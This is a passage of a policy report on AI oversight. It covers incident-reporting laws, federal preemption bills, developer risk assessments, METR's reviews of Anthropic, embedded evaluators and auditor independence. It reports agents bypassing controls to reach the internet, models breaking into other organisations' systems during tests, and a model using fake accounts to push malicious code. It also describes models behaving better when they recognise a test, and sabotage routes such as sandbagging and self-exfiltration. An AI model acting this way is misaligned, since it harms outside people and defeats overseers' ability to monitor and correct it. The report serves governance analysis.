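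Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its own framework. In California the developer may choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, that requirement was removed, along with whistleblower protection for contractors.

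This gap matters because a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's experimental agents did in July.

### Dangerous behaviour before any harm

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many warning signs. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first category unless the theft led to death or injury. The same applies to loss of control. The episodes that OpenAI has admitted, by California's account, would count only if they caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or fitted the category for deceptive models.

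That last category is the only one that requires no harm, but it covers only deception of the developer that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Deception that the developer provokes in a test designed for that purpose does not count. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), but bypassing a control does not always involve deceiving the developer.

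Developers run large numbers of tests designed to make models misbehave, so a broader definition could overwhelm a small state office if it required a report every time a test succeeded. But a state could require reports of stolen weights, or of unauthorised access to another company's systems, without requiring reports of misbehaviour in tests. Both are rarer than such misbehaviour and can be serious before anyone is injured.

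Federal law doesn't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deception that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws apply to AI companies only in particular circumstances:

- Companies with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
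- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are.

None of these rules requires a privately owned developer to tell anyone that a model tried to evade human control in testing, if no personal data leaked and no customer was harmed. Some developers disclose such events anyway. Anthropic, for example, reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

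### Federal proposals and attempts to override state law

Members of Congress have proposed both filling this gap and stopping the states from filling it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November to block state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

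Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

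The draft's audit requirements for developers were stricter than those in any of the three state laws. Illinois requires only one audit a year, starting in 2028. But the freeze would stop states from fixing the gaps in their own definitions while the technology is changing very fast. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

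Later bills include H.R. 9925, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", and it targets the gap in the state definitions. A Senate proposal would create a "duty of care" and let the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for evidence that they are taking precautions. Unlike the state laws, that duty would hold companies to a standard they had not written themselves.

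Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but unlikely to do so quickly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could set a federal standard.

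More states may pass their own AI safety laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules, and cites a Michigan bill as one example.

The existing state laws anticipate federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York can also let developers meet an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rule. Illinois is more demanding and will accept federal compliance in place of its own law only if the federal rules also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could still override Illinois's law without meeting that condition.

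## What can a company's own risk assessment establish?

Under both the American state laws and the EU AI Act, the developer is the first to judge how dangerous its model is. The EU has the most detailed official guide to making that judgement, in the safety and security chapter of its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the act in other ways. The chapter concerns only the most advanced models on the EU market, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents* by the experts who led the drafting.

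### The steps of an assessment

A developer that follows the code works through roughly these steps, shown here for the danger of cyberattacks:

1. Name the harm. Every developer must consider four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for others that its model might pose.
2. Describe how the harm could come about. A criminal with little training might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and lock its records. The scenario tells testers which abilities to look for.
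3. Set a threshold. The developer defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, based mainly on what a model can do. One tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended test network without human help.
4. Test the model. Testers give it good tools, many attempts and skilled instructions, because a half-hearted test can make a capable model look harmless. Specialists call this elicitation.
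5. Test the safeguards. Staff or outsiders try to trick the model's filters, and check how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.
6. Judge the remaining risk. The developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be with the safeguards in place, and adds a safety margin for mistakes in the tests.
7. Decide. If the risk is acceptable, the company can release the model. If not, it must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

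The code often requires developers to use the best available technique, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the danger. It gives them much more freedom in judging the results, since they draw the boundaries between risk tiers, choose the safety margin and decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach opposite decisions while both following the code.

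### Assessments by organisations that use AI

An organisation that uses AI to make decisions about people knows different things from the company that supplied it. A benefits agency that buys software to flag suspicious claims may know little about how the supplier built it, but the agency knows who its claimants are, what happens to someone the software flags, and whether caseworkers have time to check the flags.

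The EU AI Act draws on this knowledge by requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator. The EU has postponed this duty, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027, so there is no record yet of how organisations carry it out under the act.

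Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into use, and to publish the result. The assessment consists of about a hundred questions on matters such as the decision's effect on people, the quality of the data and the planned safeguards. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

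A department can't choose its own threshold, so it has less discretion than the EU code leaves to developers, but it does supply the answers that determine its score. If it reports enough safeguards, the scoring method takes 15 per cent off the risk score. A system that scores 55 per cent then drops from the third level to the second, where software may decide alone. Officials who want to automate a service could remove the requirement for a human decision-maker by describing their safeguards generously. Publishing the answers is a partial check, because outsiders can compare them with how the service treats people.

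### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic has published several assessments of its own models, and outsiders have reviewed some of them in detail. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later obligations. They rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible".

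Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model that the company calls only Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model's internal reasoning favours something its makers would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic describes eight routes to disaster, including a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting flaws in code to help later models, and copying itself to computers outside the company.

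Anthropic divided misalignment into three kinds. It may already know of a problem. An unknown problem may be pervasive, appearing in so many situations that training or testing should reveal it. Or an unknown problem may be context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The total risk is the sum, over the three kinds, of

*probability that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop*

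The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the terms. Anthropic supported its estimates with eight claims. The most important was that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to disguise what they are doing or to reason without leaving a trace in their written working. From this and other evidence, Anthropic argued that unknown pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most serious harm from other kinds of misalignment. It accepted that if the claim about covert capabilities was wrong, many of the other claims would fail too.

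According to Mowshowitz, the claims together pointed to a "very low" risk, but Anthropic settled on "low" because it had become less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that this was one step worse than the company's previous rating.

### What METR found

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after hearing its comments.

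Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it is inclined to do, but this protection shrinks as models improve, so a finding that rests on it needs new support for each more capable model.

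Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have produced it too.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an assessment correctly rates 95 per cent of safe models "low". If it also rates 60 per cent of dangerous models "low", the chance that a model rated "low" is dangerous falls only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If it rates just 10 per cent of dangerous models "low", the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

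The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

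### The assessor's stake in the answer

A developer that rates its own model as too dangerous must delay a product or pay for stronger safeguards, and a low rating avoids both in the short run. Even honest people who write and approve an assessment therefore have a reason to settle close calls in the company's favour.

Anthropic's reports contain possible signs of this. In February the company relied partly on a staff survey about what the model could do. METR found that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which could easily have been a slip. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

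The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

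But Anthropic also disclosed much that made it look worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists two ratings that the company made less favourable, one of them because a filter meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, was won over by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered. A company intent only on reassurance would have left much of it out, though readers can't know what else Anthropic withheld.

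### Thresholds that move

The August report also introduced new wording for two of Anthropic's thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. The weapons threshold is now narrower and covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, so a model that helped a weapon-maker in some other way might stay below it.

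Anthropic has loosened its commitments too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

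This defence has some merit. Developers set early thresholds without knowing much about later models, and some turned out to measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz accepts that if a company could never relax a rule, it would have to write weak rules from the start. But the point of a threshold is to settle a company's response before it has a finished model and a competitor to worry about. A change is therefore easier to trust if the company makes it before it knows the next model's results.

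### Dangers that tests miss

Testers can also run out of hard enough tests. By August, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests for automated research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The scores then no longer show the limits of a model's abilities, so the assessment has to rely on softer evidence such as staff surveys.

Mistakes in running the tests can be more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the real internet.

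Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of transcripts in that search and discovered them only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

The episode bears on the misalignment section, which relies on Anthropic noticing when a model behaves badly. Mowshowitz doubts that it would, given how long these cases went unnoticed. The episode also offers a little evidence that outside review helps, since preparing for such a review led Anthropic to a case that its own search had missed.

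### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-run test may mislead if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves better as a result. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with an Anthropic sabotage report in March. In August, Anthropic listed among its report's limitations that such awareness might be more common than it believed, but argued that this only partly undermined the results. Mowshowitz replied that the problem is worst in the most important case, a dangerously misaligned model, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well when it thinks someone is watching.

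A dispute this autumn shows how hard it is to settle what a company's own risk assessment can establish. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

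XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Either explanation would produce the same good scores, so repeating the test won't show which is right. Researchers would need other evidence, most of which the developer holds, such as internal signs of whether the model registers that it is being tested, or records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

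### Why the developer still has to go first

The best argument for self-assessment is that only the company can make the first assessment. For example, only Anthropic could search 481 million of its own transcripts, and only its staff work with Model 2. Somebody also has to assess a model during training, when a serious finding can still change the design.

Outside evaluators depend on this work. METR spent from August to October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, METR used the company's benchmark scores, training records and interviews with staff, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

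This argument supports letting developers assess their own risks first, but it doesn't follow that their assessment should be final or that they should keep the evidence to themselves. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety concern, and the redactions also protect a commercial advantage.

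Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not ready for strict verification of these assessments. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too general to prove or disprove, and sees no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more published evidence, so that competitors can copy what works and independent scientists can form their own opinions. By that standard, the "low" rating may be one of the less useful parts of Anthropic's report. The report's account of the eleven-month gap is more useful, because another developer can check its own filters for the same fault.

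## What can independent audits find, and what makes an auditor reliable?

METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment because the company let it read material the public never saw. Outsiders with such access can check whether a company follows its own procedures or test whether a system is safe. People call both of these audits, but a company can follow its procedures and still have an unsafe system.

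### A clean audit of a dangerous model

Suppose the frontier developer from the earlier example has reformed. Its framework now commits it to testing every new model's ability to break into a computer network, and to holding back any model that succeeds in more than 20 per cent of attempts. Staff run the test on time and the model succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. The right executive signs the form, and the company releases the model. An auditor who compares the framework with the logs will find nothing wrong.

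Another examiner asks what a criminal could do with the model, given repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. The company kept its promise, but a criminal who made ten attempts with its model would probably break into the network. The threshold is at fault, and an auditor of procedures is not asked to question it.

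Procedures are easier to check consistently because the auditor can compare the company's records with a written standard. This can also reveal problems that no test of a model would, such as a monitoring system that covers only some of the company's internal agents. Testers, by contrast, have no agreed standard for safety. Cotra points out that companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

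Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers one way around the missing standard. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants each developer to make specific safety claims that outsiders then try to verify or refute in public reports. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, which a single clear transcript of an attempt could refute. The method's weakness is that a developer can leave out the claim most likely to fail, unless the outsiders help choose the claims.

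Testers also need access to a model while it is still being developed. Until recently, they usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

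### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

**What the auditor examines.** The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to "the requirements of this Section", which cover the frontier AI framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and truthful statements about risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on the act's obligations in general, but the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would look at how the company carries out its framework's procedures for incidents, but the audit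 clause doesn't plainly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident to the state.

This is an audit of procedures. In the example above, the Illinois auditor would give the company a clean report.

**Independence.** Under the Illinois clause, the company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and can switch to another the following year, much as employers can under New York City's law on hiring software. The clause doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design. US law on the audits of listed companies addresses both problems. A federal board also inspects the firms that do those audits, but the Illinois clause doesn't assign any agency to inspect auditors.

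The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. These limits are reasonable for secrets that others might try to steal, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

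**Contents of the report.** The auditor must include:

- a finding on whether the company has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named and empowered senior staff to run them;
- the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages these;
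- the methods of the audit and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

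The act gives no state body an express right to the unredacted report. The agency and the attorney general can request only a version "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's freedom of information law, so legislators evidently expected that one might reach them. A company could provide one voluntarily, or a court might order a company to produce it during a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first need grounds to sue, and those grounds might be in the redacted passages. The evidence should at least survive, because the company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

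### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have let outside evaluators into their offices ahead of the 2028 date in Illinois. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give a team "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

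Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review of the August risk report. Under the new terms it has no veto, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

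| Assessor and host | Scope | Publication | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR publishes its findings; no veto | Material in predefined categories, as judged by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
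| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models, with a record of the access OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Publishes independently | Confidential information |
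| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Publishes lessons as the work goes on, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Under principles it issued in September, OpenAI can also ask its assessors for time to fix problems before they publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because attackers can use a published flaw until it is fixed. Delay is harder to justify for a finding about a company's conduct, which nobody can exploit and which may matter most before the next release.

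#### How far the access falls short

Transluce rejects the description "employee-like" for its pilot. It can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

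The rules on conversations with employees are especially restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

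These restrictions affect what an assessor can find. An assessor can see from logs which tests a company ran, but may have to talk to the engineers to learn which test they had wanted to run. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI already have an understanding that a fuller assessment will follow in early 2027. Mowshowitz sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge, but still welcomes it as valuable work by credible organisations that OpenAI let in without being forced to.

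#### What redaction does to a finding

METR's study of AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research is the best illustration so far of how redaction works. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the study lost most of its key evidence this way. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

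METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on material that other experts might read differently, rather than just trust it to copy a single decisive measurement correctly.

Withheld information was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject, because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain a lot that would help its competitors. Redaction may therefore be heaviest on the questions where competition is most intense.

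Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Neither Transluce's agreement nor the Illinois act provides for giving a government an unredacted copy.

### Independence from the client

Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges also considers METR understaffed for the task and too close to the people it assesses. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably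 have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

METR is more financially independent of the companies it examines than most accountants are. It is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies and depends on them for access.

METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is also some evidence of its independence, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to criticise the company openly. But METR agreed with the company's overall rating, so nobody has yet seen how either side would behave if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use. Gyges's point about revocable access would matter most in that case, and METR's public criticism doesn't address it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December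 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Reviewers can also be less independent if they helped build what they review. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent deception, and will now assess whether OpenAI's models deceive. METR developed an early version of the idea behind many companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI's own researchers will use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The field is small, so the people who understand the systems best have usually worked with the developers before.

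### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor from firms the regulator had certified.

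The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a friendly one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
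4. In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their reports had proved to be.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. False readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers and not merely measuring badly. With the new incentives, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The same auditing firms reported more honestly at plants in the reformed group than at plants that still hired them directly, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

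Pollution also fell by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, but the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They also had the most to fear from the regulator, which concentrated its penalties on extreme violations and could order a plant to close.

The experiment tested the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But it shows that certified professionals can produce worthless reports when their clients choose and pay them. Clients will also choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois act.

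### Would it work for AI?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same work. But only six companies signed the White House accord, and only a handful of organisations can assess their models in depth. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor chosen by lottery would soon draw the same companies again and might want to stay on good terms with them. The assessors aren't interchangeable either, since a specialist in the internal workings of models can't easily take over an examination of a company's procedures.

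Central payment would transfer more easily to AI auditing. Illinois will charge large frontier developers for administering its act, splitting the cost among them. Legislators could fund auditors the same way, so that a company would have to pay but could not punish a critical auditor by withholding the fee. This would require amending the act, which currently has each company hire its own auditor.

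An advantage of a small market is that, with six clients, a second team could re-examine part of every audit each year instead of drawing a sample. But it is hard to know what counts as an error. Pollution inspectors can compare readings from the same chimney, while two competent AI evaluators acting honestly may get different results because they use different tools and instructions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that inconsistent methods make findings hard to compare, and that a tester who ignores the software around a model can misjudge what the whole system can do. Re-checks would therefore work best on matters of record, such as whether a test took place, how many attempts the model had and whether the auditor read the relevant transcripts.

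The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI oversight. Gujarat's plants polluted less when accurate reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. An equally accurate report on a frontier developer would reach Illinois officials with the company's redactions, and under the White House accord it would go to a committee of the company's own board.

### The dispute over who is qualified

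The companies that signed the accord have until 31 December to hire an external auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't say who qualifies as one. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assurance firm Schellman, objected to this omission in November. Desai argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a broad endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

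Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Strict accreditation rules would bring business to firms like Schellman and could exclude small research nonprofits, so Desai has a commercial interest in such rules. The complaint about the accord's wording is still correct. The Gujarat results also support the demand for rules on conflicts of interest and for checks on assessors' work. They give less support to accreditation by itself, because the auditors there also had official certificates.

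In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its later work goes much further, but it grew out of research on what models can do, whereas an accounting or cybersecurity firm starts from experience of how organisations keep and break their own rules. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

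Separating the two meanings of "audit" makes the dispute easier to resolve. Assurance firms are better trained to interview staff, sample records, document evidence and otherwise check whether a company followed its framework. Specialist evaluators are better placed to judge whether the framework's tests would reveal a dangerous model. Illinois asks its auditors to have both kinds of skill, but to judge only compliance. Audits under the accord assess whether a company's controls work, which requires the evaluators' skills, but a company could still meet its commitment by hiring an assurance firm.

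### Licensing the verifiers

Some proposals would have government decide who is qualified. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) is an influential example. Government would define the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private organisations to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed organisation but could choose which one. The licensing agency would supervise these organisations and withdraw the licence of any that failed. Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

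California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

Licensing would fill the gap in the accord by setting minimum standards for expertise and independence. Private organisations can also pay more than most governments, which helps them recruit people who could work for a developer instead. If several compete, they also have a reason to find quicker and more revealing tests.

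Auditors paid by the companies they judge also have a reason to be lenient. Evidence from other industries suggests that the danger is real. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where licensed private garages carry out the tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found a similar pattern among credit rating agencies. As a third large agency gained market share, the two established ones gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

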